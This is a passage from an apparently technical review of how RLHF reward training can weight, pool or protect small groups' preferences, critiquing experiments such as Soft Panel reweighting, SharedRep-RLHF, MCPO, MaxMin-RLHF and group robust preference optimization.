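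A better control would be to train on 145 raters drawn at random, ignoring the quotas, for the same number of steps, but the paper reports no such control. The researchers also drew only one Hard Panel for their main experiments. Their confidence intervals account for variation between rankings and questions, but not between panels or training runs.

Comparing the Soft Panel with unweighted training gives a better estimate of what the weights achieved, because both used all the data for two passes. The gain was small, and it may not come from the population weights. The Soft Panel also divides each rater's loss by the number of comparisons that rater made, whereas the baseline appears to weight all comparisons equally. Some of the gain could therefore come from limiting the influence of the busiest raters. Training on all raters with this division but without the population weights would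 separate the two effects.

The experiment may also have applied the Soft Panel's weights too weakly. The researchers divided the weighted loss in each batch of comparisons by the total weight in that batch. If a batch held only one comparison, that comparison's weight would cancel out. In the running example, South's intended 30% share of influence would fall to about 29% with batches of 32 and about 21% with batches of four. PRISM raters' weights vary more than the weights in this example, so the loss of influence could be larger.

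The panel matched American adults on seven traits, but only 56 of its 145 members lived in the US, and 27 lived in the UK. If the aim was to learn American values, it is odd that the panel did better than the US subset, and the result is easier to explain by repetition or chance.

No person judged the answers either. GPT-5.2 ranked them, and its repeated rankings were largely consistent, but this does not show that Americans would have agreed with those rankings. When two answers differed in length, GPT-5.2 ranked the longer one higher 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably call this a mild preference, but it is larger than the Soft Panel's margin over unweighted training.

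They conclude that ensuring representation when collecting preferences works better than correcting the data afterwards. Their experiment doesn't test this, because both panels were made by selecting or reweighting raters from an existing dataset. The experiment gives weak support for population weights and doesn't show whether discarding 90% of the comparisons is ever a good idea.

### Do loss weights still work in large networks?

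Weighting the loss may barely change what a network learns if the network is large enough to fit every comparison. When nothing in the data contradicts a comparison, the network can keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the two answers' scores. Giving the comparison a weight of 3 makes the gap grow faster but doesn't change which answer scores higher.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs, with weights of up to 256 to 1 in favour of one animal. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but their effect had largely disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. A common form of regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the effect. Removing examples from one class had a lasting effect.

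This last result probably doesn't explain why the Hard Panel, which removes raters, beat the Soft Panel, which weights them, because the Soft Panel model was trained for only two passes over the data. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their effect, whereas developers normally trained it for three or four.

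Later work explains why the weights matter early in training. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal theory of Byrd and Lipton's finding. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, show that a network trained without weights learns to distinguish common classes first. In their experiment with handwritten digits, such a network learned to tell two common digits apart by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate two rare ones. With weights, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. The effect of weights may also depend on model size. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) cites research in which larger models responded less to weights than smaller ones.

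Preference data differs from these classification tasks when several people judge the same pair. In the running example, no network of any size can fit all 1,000 conflicting picks. The best fit is still the weighted share that chose A, so the weights keep their effect however long training lasts.

That protection disappears when each person rates different answers, as PRISM's participants mostly did, because a large network can then memorise each pick. When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of their labels at random, the effect of the weights still faded, since each image had only one label for the network to memorise. A developer who relies on weights should therefore collect several judgements of each pair where possible, and avoid many passes through the data.

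More recent evidence from a language model shows that weights can have a large effect under ordinary conditions. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 30 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), seven-eighths from general knowledge texts and one-eighth from mathematics. Doubling the relative weight of the mathematics, with the same data, raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also rose slightly. The model was pretrained on far more text than it could memorise, so this result doesn't establish that weights work equally well in fine-tuning on a few thousand comparisons.

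The evidence is more limited for preference fine-tuning itself. The Soft Panel's small gain is consistent with an effect from reweighting. Ramesh and colleagues, who adjust group weights during training, also improved results for the worst-served group on Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model.

The same pretraining paper explains why weighting a group's ratings differs from drawing them more often. Both methods change the model in the same direction on average, but with different amounts of noise. A batch of 32 comparisons drawn without reweighting contains about three from South. If their weights give South 30% of the influence, those three comparisons determine 30% of the update, and South has no influence on a batch that happens to include none of its ratings. Drawing South's comparisons more often would put nine or ten in each batch. This makes the updates smoother, but the extra draws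 come from the same 100 people and add no information about South.

### Exaggeration and false group claims

Large weights give raters an incentive to be dishonest. Under equal group weights, each South rater counts as nine North raters, and one changed pick in South moves the pooled preference by 0.5 points. Raters therefore gain more by exaggerating their preferences or falsely claiming to belong to South. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that raters become strategic once they understand how a developer combines their judgements. PRISM's participants didn't have this incentive, because nobody had told them that their ratings would count differently.

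The simpler trick is to lie about which group one belongs to. If 31 people in North who prefer A, about 5% of North's supporters of A, say they are from South, South's apparent preference for A rises from 10% to 31%, and A wins under equal group weights. People who disagree with South have the most to gain from lying, so reweighting could amplify the views it was meant to balance. One false claim by a supporter of A moves the result 0.43 points towards A, whereas one by a supporter of B moves it only 0.01 points towards B.

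Language models could make this easier to do at scale. *Two-Faced Social Agents* (2025) finds that models instructed to imitate people from different groups vary their stated preferences plausibly, and warns that someone could use them to bias surveys. A developer could require proof of group membership, but that would add to the privacy risks of recording people's traits and might drive away the people whose feedback it most needs.

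Leximin is especially vulnerable to people who lie about their traits. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), it raises the lowest selection probabilities without limiting the highest. Someone who falsely claims a rare combination of traits that the quotas require can make their selection almost certain. Since the Soft Panel uses the selection probabilities as weights, the same lie would also give that person a large weight.

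Minimizing the highest selection probability would protect best against manipulation, but *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that such methods can leave many volunteers with no chance of selection. It proposes choosing the most random lottery that meets the quotas, and proves that this resists manipulation equally well under certain assumptions. This lottery seems a better starting point than leximin for a developer who expects raters to learn the rules.

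Raters can exaggerate when a method infers how strongly they feel from many choices, but not in a single choice between A and B, where the best they can do is pick the answer they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) studies methods that estimate each rater's scores and choose the policy with the highest total. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a better result by misreporting.

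In one of the researchers' examples, rater 1 values option $a$ at 0.5 and option $b$ at 0.75, and rater 2 values them at 0.5 and 0. Option $a$ wins with a total of 1 to 0.75. If rater 1 acts as though their own values were three times as large, the totals become 2 for $a$ and 2.25 for $b$, so $b$ wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rater 1 can do this by picking $b$ over $a$ about 68% of the time instead of 56%, so no single pick looks like a lie. The researchers prove that even one dishonest rater can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

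They also prove that any method that prevents this (a "strategyproof" method) achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, where $k$ is the number of raters. With 1,000 raters, the guarantee would be at most one-thousandth of the best possible benefit. The proof relies on a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. Following one rater works very badly if everyone else wants the opposite, and the two fixed options may both be bad. The typical loss could be much smaller than in the worst case.

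To get around the result, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the median of the raters' estimated parameters instead of the average, then choose a policy cautiously given the remaining uncertainty. A rater cannot move a median further by becoming more extreme. Under their assumptions, the gain from lying shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons, and the policy approaches the best average result as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. These assumptions are demanding, since scores must be linear in known features and the policy must be able to vary each feature independently.

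The method also works poorly for small groups. A median depends little on how far away the minority is, so if most of North agrees on a feature, South has almost no influence on it. Giving South's raters more weight in the median would restore some of that influence, but it would also restore raters' incentive to claim they are from South.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) suggest holding a separate vote on each choice the model has to make. A vote records only which option a person prefers, so people gain nothing by exaggerating. They prove that this method is strategyproof if each choice has two options and people's preferences are linear in known features. But majority votes don't show the size of the disagreement, and if votes were weighted differently by group, people would still have an incentive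 to lie about which group they belong to.

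## Can a small group's preferences be learned from few ratings?

A larger weight gives a small group more influence over the reward model, but it doesn't make the estimate of the group's preferences more accurate. In the running example, the 100 raters from South give an estimate of the group's 10% preference for A with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/100}$, or 3 percentage points. With ten raters, the standard error would be about 9.5 points. Multiplying the loss on those ten ratings by ten wouldn't change South's estimate, because every term in South's loss would grow by the same factor. It would only carry more of the estimate's error into the pooled preference. Under equal group weights, South would contribute 4.7 points to the pooled standard error with ten raters, compared with 1.5 points with 100.

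Small samples also produce extreme scores. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten South raters would prefer A. Training a reward model on their ratings alone would then keep pushing A's score further below B's, because no finite score gap fits best. If two of the ten preferred A, the score gap would be 1.39 instead of the correct 2.20. This example covers only one pair of answers, while a real reward model has to score answers to many thousands of prompts, most of which nobody in South has rated.

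Extra ratings from the same few people help less than the same number of ratings from new people. *Who and What?* (2026) repeats an analysis of POPQUORN, a dataset in which people rated texts for properties such as offensiveness and politeness. The original analysis treated each rating as independent. When the new one allowed for each person's tendency to rate high or low, the estimated effect for Black raters hardly changed, but its standard error rose from 0.045 to 0.160 and it was no longer statistically significant. The other groups' standard errors also grew by a factor of about 3.6, as if the study had lost 12 of every 13 ratings. The loss may be smaller when raters compare texts, because a rater's general strictness cancels out. Personal tastes still affect comparisons, though, so ten people who make 100 comparisons each are a poor substitute for 1,000 people who make one each.

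### Separate and shared reward models

One way to learn what South wants is to train a reward model on South's ratings alone, as Chakraborty and colleagues did for each of their groups. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, give a bound on the error of such a model:

$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u^*\| \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N_u} + \lambda b^2}.$$

Here $\theta_u^*$ are the parameters that describe group $u$'s preferences, $\hat\theta_u$ are their estimates, $d$ is the number of parameters and $N_u$ is the number of comparisons from the group. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $\gamma$ depends on how large the scores can get. The term $\lambda b^2$ comes from a penalty that keeps the estimates stable, and it can be made very small. The error bound therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N_u}$. South has a ninth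 as many comparisons as North, so its bound is three times as large.

SharedRep-RLHF reduces the number of parameters that each group has to learn for itself. A language model first turns each prompt and answer into a list of $d$ features, $\phi(x,y)$. A shared layer, trained on everyone's comparisons, condenses them into $K$ traits, which might include brevity or accuracy. Each group then has its own $K$ weights, which add up to one and set how much each trait counts:

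$$r_u(x,y) = \phi(x,y)^\top B\, w_u,$$

where the matrix $B$ is the shared layer and $w_u$ are the group's weights. Mukherjee and colleagues give this model the same bound as before, up to a constant, but with $N$, the number of comparisons from all groups, in place of $N_u$:

$$\|\hat B\hat w_u - B^* w_u^*\| \;\le\; C'\sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 N} + \lambda b^2}.$$

If the constants are equal, South's bound falls by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

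This bound can't be right, because it implies that a single rating from South would be enough if North supplied a million. With two groups and $K=2$, the shared model can give each group its own column of $B$, which reproduces any pair of separate models. The best fit to the ratings is then the same with or without the shared layer, so the error must be the same too. The proof seems to go wrong when it adds up each group's error over that group's own comparisons, then treats the total as one group's error over everyone's comparisons.

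Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, give a more believable result for a similar problem. They consider $T$ large groups with $n_1$ examples each and a small group with $n_2$. If all the groups use the same $k$ traits, the small group's error is of the order of

$$\frac{dk}{n_1 T} + \frac{k}{n_2} \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad \frac{d}{n_2}.$$

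The first term is the error from learning the traits, which all groups share. The second is the error from learning how much the small group cares about each trait, and only that group's own ratings reduce it. Suppose there are 1,000 features, five traits and 100 large groups with 1,000 ratings each. Ignoring constants, a small group with 100 ratings has an error of 0.1 with sharing and 10 without. With ten ratings, its error is 0.55 with sharing and 100 without. Sharing reduces the error at least 100-fold in both cases, but the error with ten ratings is still more than five times the error with 100.

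The large groups must also differ enough to reveal all the traits. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which combines a shared layer with a few parameters for each rater, assumes that the raters' preferences together cover every dimension. If South cares about a form of politeness that nobody else notices, no amount of data from North will teach the shared layer to detect it. Leaving out such a trait biases the scores. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) accordingly finds that sharing greatly reduces the number of samples needed but adds a bias term to the error.

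### When did sharing help?

Mukherjee and colleagues compared shared and separate reward models on two main tasks with simulated groups. In one, GPT-2 continued film reviews. The majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were positive (70% of its score) and short (30%). In the other, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K. Correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores, and the other 80% was for brevity in the majority's score and for detailed, step-by-step explanation in the minority's.

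The researchers trained every policy with the maximin rule, which favours the worst-served group. The table shows the minority's average score and how often the minority scored the policy's answer higher than the answer from a policy trained on the groups' true preferences.

| Task | Minority share | Score, separate models | Score, shared layer | Win rate, separate models | Win rate, shared layer |
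|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
| Film reviews | 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| Film reviews | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| Film reviews | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| Mathematics | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
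| Mathematics | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| Mathematics | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

The policy trained on true preferences scored 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, and neither method came close to those scores. On film reviews, the shared layer did better than the other method at every minority share, though its lead shrank from 0.097 at 1% to 0.052 at 20%. On mathematics, it did better at shares up to 10% and worse at 15% and 20%.

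This pattern fits the theory that sharing data helps most when a group has few ratings and wants similar things to everyone else. The film groups both liked short reviews. The mathematics groups agreed on correctness but wanted opposite things otherwise, so once the minority had enough ratings of its own, the majority's data may have hurt more than it helped.

But the mathematics results are too erratic to show where the change occurs. The score with separate models fell from 0.239 to 0.137 when the minority's share rose from 1% to 5%, though more data should not make a model worse. The margins of error, at 0.004 or less, are too small to explain that drop, so they probably leave out the variation between training runs. The shared layer's score fell from 0.310 to 0.270 as the minority's data grew twentyfold, which suggests it was learning little from that data.

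The cause of the gains is also unclear. There were only two groups, and $K$ was 2 for film reviews and 16 for mathematics, so the shared model could in principle have fitted any pair of separate models. The researchers stopped reward training after five passes through the film data and three through the mathematics data. The majority's ratings may have helped the shared layer learn faster, an advantage that longer training would have removed.

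An inaccurate minority reward model can hurt the majority too. With a 1% minority on film reviews, the majority's score was 0.445 with separate models and 0.693 with the shared layer. The maximin rule trains the policy on whichever group appears worst served, so the policy learns noise if that group's reward model is mostly noise.

The simulated raters followed a formula and never made mistakes. Members of a real group disagree with one another, as they did in the YouGov survey in five countries, so a real group would probably need more ratings than the simulated groups did.

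### Partial pooling in surveys

Survey researchers face the same problem when they use a national poll to estimate opinion in a small region. According to *Bounding MrP* (2026), the standard approach in political science is multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP). A researcher fits a model that predicts the answers of each narrow category of people, such as women over 65 with a degree, then averages the predictions for a region, weighting each category by its census count there.

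The first step relies on partial pooling, which mixes a group's own average with the overall average. In its simplest form, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$\tilde p_g = \frac{\hat p_g + \kappa_g\,\bar p}{1+\kappa_g}, \qquad \kappa_g = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g\,\tau^2},$$

where $\hat p_g$ is the group's own average, $\bar p$ is the overall average, $n_g$ is the number of raters in the group, $\sigma_g^2$ is the variance within the group and $\tau$ is the typical difference between groups. As *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) points out, the estimate for a tiny group approaches the overall average, while a very large group keeps its own. The data also determine how much to pool. *Know your population and know your model* (2019) explains that researchers estimate the spread between groups along with everything else.

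Suppose groups typically differ from the average by 20 points. With South's 100 raters, partial pooling would move its estimated preference for A only from 10% to 11%. If South had ten raters, one of whom preferred A, the overall average would be 69% and partial pooling would move South's estimate from 10% to 21%.

That is a worse estimate than South's own average. Partial pooling would reduce the standard error from 9.5 to 7.7 points but add a bias of about 11 points, so the typical error would rise to about 13 points. For another group of ten raters, whose true preference was 55%, the typical error would fall from about 16 to 11 points. Partial pooling reduces the average error across groups, but it can increase the error for unusual groups, which pooled training already serves worst.

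One remedy is to pull a group's estimate towards the average of similar groups instead of the average of everyone. *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors* (2019) describes polls that do this using each US state's region and past votes. Doing the same for South would require other groups with similar preferences. Poststratification, the second step of MRP, also needs census figures for every combination of traits within the region, which raking was designed to do without.

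A developer could apply partial pooling by training a reward model to produce common scores for everyone and a correction for each group, with a penalty on large corrections. The scores for a group with few ratings would then stay close to the common scores, while those for a group with many ratings could differ more.

### Balancing groups during training

Another approach is to train a common starting model and let each user adapt it. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) studies this for federated learning, in which users' ratings never leave their devices. In each round, a server sends the current reward model to a few users' devices, each device trains it on its user's ratings, and the server averages the results. After the last round, each user fine-tunes the common model to get a personal one.

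The researchers simulated 40 users in four groups that differed in whether they wanted simple or expert answers, and humorous or serious ones. With ten users per group, the common model was no better than guessing, at 50.4% accuracy. After ten steps of fine-tuning for each user, average accuracy was 93.5%. Kim and colleagues argue that averaging strengthens the model's ability to tell a humorous answer from a serious one, because all users need it. In their account, the users' opposite preferences cancel out, so the common model can detect the relevant differences but doesn't favor either kind of answer.

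When two groups had 15 users and two had five, the preferences no longer cancelled out. The common model strongly favored the larger groups' preferences, and accuracy was 61.8% after ten steps of fine-tuning. Drawing at least one user from each group in every round raised it to 92.4%. The researchers' method, FedGD, does this without group labels. It clusters users by which of several trial models best fits their ratings, then draws from small clusters more often. It worked about as well with two or three clusters as with the correct four.

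Imbalance mainly slowed training. When the researchers doubled the number of rounds to 400, ordinary federated training reached 90.6% after ten steps of fine-tuning and 93.8% after 80, the same as FedGD. Each simulated user had about 1,200 comparisons to train on, so the experiment tests the effect of having few members in a group but not of having few ratings.

The evidence from real people is weaker. On summaries rated by 34 annotators, FedGD reached 64.4% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for ordinary federated training. The test had 50 comparisons per annotator and the researchers ran it once, so chance could easily explain the difference, although two larger models showed similar gains. FedGD also produces a separate reward model for each user, so a developer who wants one policy for everyone would still have to decide how to combine these models.

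### Adapting a general reward model to a country

*Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, an anonymous manuscript, starts from a general reward model and fine-tunes it on one country's comparisons from PRISM. Its method, MCPO, reduces the weight of comparisons in which the country's rater disagreed with the general model. If the general model gave the rater's choice a probability $p$, the weight is

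$$W = \min\!\left(\frac{p}{1-p},\, 1\right).$$

The reasoning is that strong disagreement often signals a bad label. The manuscript's examples of comparisons with the most extreme disagreement include a preferred answer that ended in stray computer code. They also include a preferred answer that called a political party a party for white middle-aged people. The manuscript labels this an "unwarranted opinion", but a rater could sincerely prefer that answer.

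In the running example, the rule would move South's apparent preference closer to North's. The pooled model gives B a 36% chance, so each South rating for B would get a weight of $0.36/0.64 = 0.56$ and each rating for A a weight of 1. South's apparent preference for A would rise from 10% to 16.5%. Partial pooling has a similar effect, but it shrinks as a group supplies more ratings, while MCPO's effect would be just as strong with a million ratings from South.

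The manuscript tests the method on seven countries, with two general reward models. An optional step discards the comparisons on which the country and the general model agree. The table shows average accuracy on each country's held-out comparisons.

| Method | OpenAssistant model | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no fine-tuning | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.1% | 62.9% |
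| MCPO, weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| MCPO, weighting and discarding | 62.7% | 61.1% |

The best version of MCPO beat ordinary fine-tuning by 0.6 points for one model and 0.1 for the other, and the best version was different for each model. The gain of "up to 7 points" reported in the abstract comes from Mexico alone.

On the comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the general OpenAssistant model, ordinary fine-tuning correctly predicted 27.4% of their choices, while MCPO's weighting predicted only 18.2%. The manuscript describes the lower figure as a sign of balance, but it means the reward model fits a group with unusual preferences less well. Adding the discarding step raised accuracy to 40.6%.

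MCPO also matched countries' answers in GlobalOpinionQA better than the general model did, with an average similarity of 89.7% against 83.0%. However, this test covered only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, chosen because MCPO had done best there on PRISM. Even so, MCPO did slightly worse than the general model in Australia.

### Collecting more ratings from small groups

A developer who hasn't yet collected the ratings can recruit more people from small groups, which survey researchers call oversampling. If 500 of the 1,000 raters came from each group, weighting the groups equally would also weight every rater equally. The effective sample size would be 1,000, compared with 360 for 900 raters from North and 100 from South. The standard error of South's preference for A would fall from 3 to 1.3 points, and North's would rise only from 1.5 to 2.0.

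The best mix of ratings depends on the weights the developer intends to use. If the developer collected 500 ratings from each group and then decided to count every person equally, South's weight would fall back to 10% and the effective sample size would be only 610. Collecting ratings in proportion to the intended group weights avoids this loss, which is a reason to choose the weights before recruiting anyone.

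People from small groups often cost more to recruit. Meta, for example, needed a second round of recruitment to find enough of them for Community Alignment. Suppose a rating from South costs five times as much as one from North, so 900 North ratings and 100 South ratings cost as much as 1,400 North ratings. If the groups are equally varied and will have equal weight, a fixed budget gives the most precise estimate when the ratio of South to North ratings is $1/\sqrt{5}$. The same budget would then buy about 430 ratings from North and 194 from South. On an evenly split question, the standard error would fall from 2.6 to 2.2 percentage points, even though the total number of ratings would drop by more than a third.

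Oversampling also places a greater burden on small communities. If South had 5,000 members and North 45,000, recruiting 500 people from each would involve one in ten people in South and one in 90 in North. Several developers might approach the same community, and the people who speak English and have spare time would probably do most of the work. Paying them properly helps, but members of small groups still face a greater privacy risk.

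### Can AI models stand in for missing raters?

Instructing an AI model to answer as a person from South would be much cheaper. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested this idea with 23 openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters. The models rated on a five-point scale how intimate, offensive or polite a text was, and the researchers compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. They scored the similarity of two distributions of ratings by how much probability must move along the scale, and how far, to turn one into the other. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

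Without demographic instructions, the models came closest to White and college-educated raters. Instruction-trained models, the kind developers use in chatbots, matched White raters better than Black raters by an average of 0.047, which is equivalent to moving about a fifth of the probability by one point on the scale.

Telling a model which group to imitate often brought its ratings closer to those of majority groups but further from those of minority groups. This was especially true for offensiveness, where specifying two traits, such as race and gender, increased the harm. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out in the average over all groups. Larger models had the same problem. The study doesn't cover the largest commercial models or comparisons of chatbot answers, so a developer would have to test those separately with real raters from the group.

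More simulated ratings wouldn't correct a bias, just as more ratings from unrepresentative people wouldn't. If a model imitating South preferred A 25% of the time when the true rate was 10%, a million simulated ratings would give an estimate about as accurate as one from four real South raters, which would have a standard error of 15 points.

*PoSSUM* (2025) uses AI models to estimate how social media users will vote. It applies MRP to the models' output because stereotypes can exaggerate the differences between groups, and it claims only that this corrects the problem "to some degree". Partial pooling can shrink an exaggerated difference, but if a model makes South's preferences too much like North's, pooling will move the estimate even further from the truth.

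## Should training protect the group it serves worst?

The rules discussed so far fix each group's weight before training. A developer could instead let the results set the weights, by finding the group that the policy currently serves worst and training for that group until another one is worse off. The principle behind this is called maximin, because it maximises the minimum. If $U_g(\pi)$ measures how well a policy $\pi$ serves group $g$, the rule chooses the policy that achieves

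$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{g}\, U_g(\pi).$$

In the running example, always giving A yields 70% approval in North and 10% in South, while always giving B yields 30% and 90%. If the developer had to pick one answer for everybody, they would choose B under maximin, because its minimum of 30% is higher than A's 10%. But a policy can vary its answers. If it gives A a share $q$ of the time, approval is $0.3 + 0.4q$ in North and $0.9 - 0.8q$ in South. Both are 50% at $q = 0.5$, and any other $q$ leaves one group below 50%, so the maximin policy gives A half the time.

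Average approval per person falls from 64% to 50%. Compared with always giving A, 40 more people in South approve and 180 fewer in North.

The result doesn't depend on the size of the groups or on how strongly each one leans. If 49% of South preferred A instead of 10%, always giving A would match the preference of 70% of North and 49% of South, but maximin would still give A half the time. That would lower North's share by 20 points to raise South's by one.

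### Why put the worst-off first?

John Rawls gave the best-known defence of maximin. He argued that inequalities in wealth and power are just only if they benefit the least advantaged members of society. He thought people behind the veil of ignorance would agree to this. They would choose the society whose worst position was best, because they would not know their chances of ending up in each position, and a bad position could ruin their lives.

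The economist John Harsanyi replied that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the option with the highest average. In the example, such a person has a 90% chance of being in North. They have a 64% chance of getting the answer they prefer if the model always gives A, but only a 50% chance under maximin.

Harsanyi has the better argument for most chatbot answers, because the developer knows roughly how big the groups are and few answers affect anyone's whole life. Rawls also applied his principle to goods that everyone needs, such as income, rather than to the satisfaction of every preference, and only after securing equal basic liberties. Maximin is easier to defend when a bad answer does lasting harm, as wrong medical advice in a minority language can, than when it only gets the tone of an email wrong.

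Chakraborty and colleagues take the rule from the economist Amartya Sen's work on social choice and state it in terms of the least satisfied individual. Their method protects groups instead, which can give a different result from protecting individuals. When the policy always gives A, 360 people don't get the answer they prefer, and 270 of them are in North. Maximin over groups treats those 270 as well served because most other people in North get the answer they prefer.

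Maximin also requires a developer to compare how well off South and North are, whereas maximising an average requires comparing how much people gain or lose from a change.

### MaxMin-RLHF

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, starts by sorting raters into groups, so it needs no demographic labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The procedure then repeats two steps:

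1. For each rater, calculate how probable each reward model makes all of that rater's picks taken together, and assign the rater to the model with the highest figure.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the raters assigned to it.

The procedure stops when the raters' group assignments no longer change. In the main experiments, it had sorted all 60 simulated raters correctly after four rounds, but those raters came from two groups with opposite tastes, and real groups overlap far more.

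The algorithm then trains the policy. At each step, it calculates the average score that each group's reward model gives to the policy's current answers. It then updates the policy to raise the score of whichever group has the lowest average, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

Because the algorithm averages over prompts, a group's high approval on one question can offset its low approval on another. Suppose there is a second question on which 55% of North and 10% of South prefer answer C to answer D. If the developer applied maximin to each question separately, both groups would get 50% approval on both. If the developer applied it to the average instead, the model would give A 87.5% of the time on the first question and always give D on the second. Approval would then average 55% in each group, because North is almost evenly split on the second question and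 loses little when the answer is always D. But South's approval on the first question would be only 20%, and the higher average would do little to make up for that if the first question were about South's religion and the second about spreadsheets.

The researchers tested the method on Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, with the three pairs of simulated groups described earlier. The table shows each group's win rate against the original model, again with GPT-4 as the judge. In the 10:1 data, the first group in each pair is the larger.

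| Group | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 data | Pooled, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, first group (elementary-level answers) | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| Pair 1, second group (PhD-level answers) | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Pair 2, first group | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Pair 2, second group | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Pair 3, first group | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, second group | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

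MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's win rate by about 12 points on average compared with pooled training on 10:1 data. But the researchers describe the raters who trained its reward models as evenly split between the two groups, and they report no separate ratio for the MaxMin-RLHF policies. Pooled training on 1:1 data therefore looks like the fair comparison, and against it the second group's average gain is about 4 points. Most of the apparent benefit seems to come from balanced data, whose effect a developer could imitate by giving the groups equal weight.

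Even the 4 points are uncertain, because with 50 test prompts each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. MaxMin-RLHF beat balanced pooling for all six groups, but these results amount to only three independent trials because each pair came from a single policy. The experiment also doesn't show how well the method works for a small group. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with different group sizes, the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's.

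### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Group Robust Preference Optimization, by Ramesh and colleagues, applies a similar idea to DPO. (It shares its initials with group relative policy optimization, an unrelated and widely used training algorithm.) It minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\, L_g(\pi) \;=\; \min_{\pi}\,\max_{\alpha}\,\sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\pi),$$

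where the weights $\alpha_g$ are not negative and add up to one. The two sides are equal because the maximum on the right puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. With $N$ comparisons in total and $N_g$ from group $g$, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the whole dataset, note its group $g$, and calculate its loss $\ell$.
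2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $\exp(\eta\,\ell\,N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the policy on this comparison, multiplying the size of the update by $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being sampled less often. A group's weight depends on its accumulated loss, so it changes little after one bad draw but a lot if the loss stays high.

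Suppose the weights start at 90% for North and 10% for South, and the policy starts at the pooled fit, which predicts that 64% prefer A. The average loss is then 0.62 in North and 0.96 in South. If the policy stayed fixed, South's weight would rise to about 13.6% after 1,000 draws with $\eta = 0.001$. In real training the policy moves too, and the weights stop shifting when the losses are equal, which happens when South's weight is one third and A and B tie. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the final policy does too.

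Ramesh and colleagues prove that the worst group's loss approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof requires a convex loss, and they show that the loss is convex when training changes only the model's last layer. The bound also depends on the size of the smallest group, so with South at 10% of the data, reaching the same guarantee takes five times as many steps as with two equal groups. The bound applies to the average of all the models produced during training, but the algorithm as written returns the last one.

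Simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons tested adaptive weights against ordinary training and against fixed weights that correct for group size. When the groups differed only in size, the adaptive weights did about as well as the fixed weights or slightly better. When one group's preferences were harder to learn, the fixed weights couldn't compensate, but the adaptive weights helped. This is the main practical argument for adapting the weights during training.

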